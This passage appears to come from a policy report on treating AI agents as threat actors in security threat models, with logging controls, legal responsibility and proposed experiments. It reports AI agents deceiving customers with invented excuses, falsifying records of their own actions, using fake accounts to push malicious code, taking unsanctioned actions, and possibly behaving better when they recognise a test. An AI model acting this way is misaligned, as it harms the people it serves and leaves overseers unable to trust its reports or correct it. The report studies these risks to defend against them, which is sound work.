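| Attacker profile | Burglar, fraud gang or spy | Also the agent, with its skills, access and running time |

The boiler company's team would now ask what the assistant might do when it can't complete a request. It might, for example, email another customer an invented reason to give up their appointment. The team would already have examined the send tool because of the burglar's attack, but mainly as a way for data to leak. Treating the assistant as a possible source of threat adds the risk that it deceives customers. The team can still address this with an ordinary restriction that lets the send tool deliver messages only to the customer who wrote in.

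Records of what an agent does also need more protection. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that the agent under investigation may also be the component reporting what happened, so its account can't be relied on to be complete. In the OpenAI case, Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A separate program should therefore log each tool call and store the log where the agent has no write access.

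Attacker profiles written for people don't fit AI agents well. RAND's categories assume that an operation with more skilled workers needs more money, but hundreds of agents can work for days without salaries. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes agents as combining the traits of insiders and outsiders. They have access from the start, and they may overwhelm security measures that depend on human labour.

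### What changes in a policymaker's scenario

In the form of ATHI, the invented example becomes:

*A repair company's AI assistant (actor) has no free appointments, so it tells another customer that her engineer is ill (technique). She gives up her appointment (harm) and spends a winter weekend without heating (impact).*

A court cannot punish an AI assistant as it could a burglar, so the scenario needs another entry for whoever gave the assistant its task and access. The scenario is also hard to place in Rescorla's division between safety and security, because the customer has been deceived although nobody involved is malicious.

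The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among developers, deployers, suppliers of tools, outside services and users. That is reasonable, but the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular shows how two parties can both leave a task undone. A rule could require one named party to confirm that a test is isolated before it starts.

A policymaker also has to consider whether victims will notice an intrusion. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed theirs, so a law that relied on victims to complain would have missed these cases. A duty to report incidents would help, but OpenAI told ITPro that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting misalignment.

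Lawmakers have begun to treat AI agents as threat actors. The EU's code of practice already counts AI models among the insiders that a company's security must withstand. In September, METR's president testified at a US Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). The word "rogue" could draw attention away from the company that gave an agent its access, so every scenario should also name that company.

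### Evidence that would decide between the two views

Both sides recommend isolation and limited permissions. They disagree about whether a team will choose these controls well enough if it considers only outsiders, accidents and human insiders. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of engineers the same agent system and budget, and asking only one group to treat the agent as a possible threat actor. They could then give capable agents difficult, sometimes impossible tasks in a sealed copy of each group's system. If both groups' controls let through equally few harmful actions and left the systems equally useful, treating the agent as a threat actor would add nothing.

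*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tests part of this by recreating reported incidents and measuring how often models cause harm, first in the original conditions and then with all controls in place. In the "failure escalation" category, one model caused harm in 17% of runs without the controls and in none with them. The other models caused no harm either way. This result is encouraging, but because the controls were applied together, it doesn't show which one worked. Researchers would need to test them separately, for example by narrowing only the permissions in one set of runs and clarifying only the instructions in another.

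Nobody yet knows how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI's figures imply that nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or 21%, included unsanctioned actions, while Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006. The two rates aren't comparable, because most of Anthropic's tests had no internet connection and some of AISI's agents reused material that earlier agents had left behind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers by May 2026, but that count isn't enough to calculate a rate.

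According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, good results would be weak evidence of how they behave in real use, and companies would have to monitor agents at work. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, which would help show which explanation is right.
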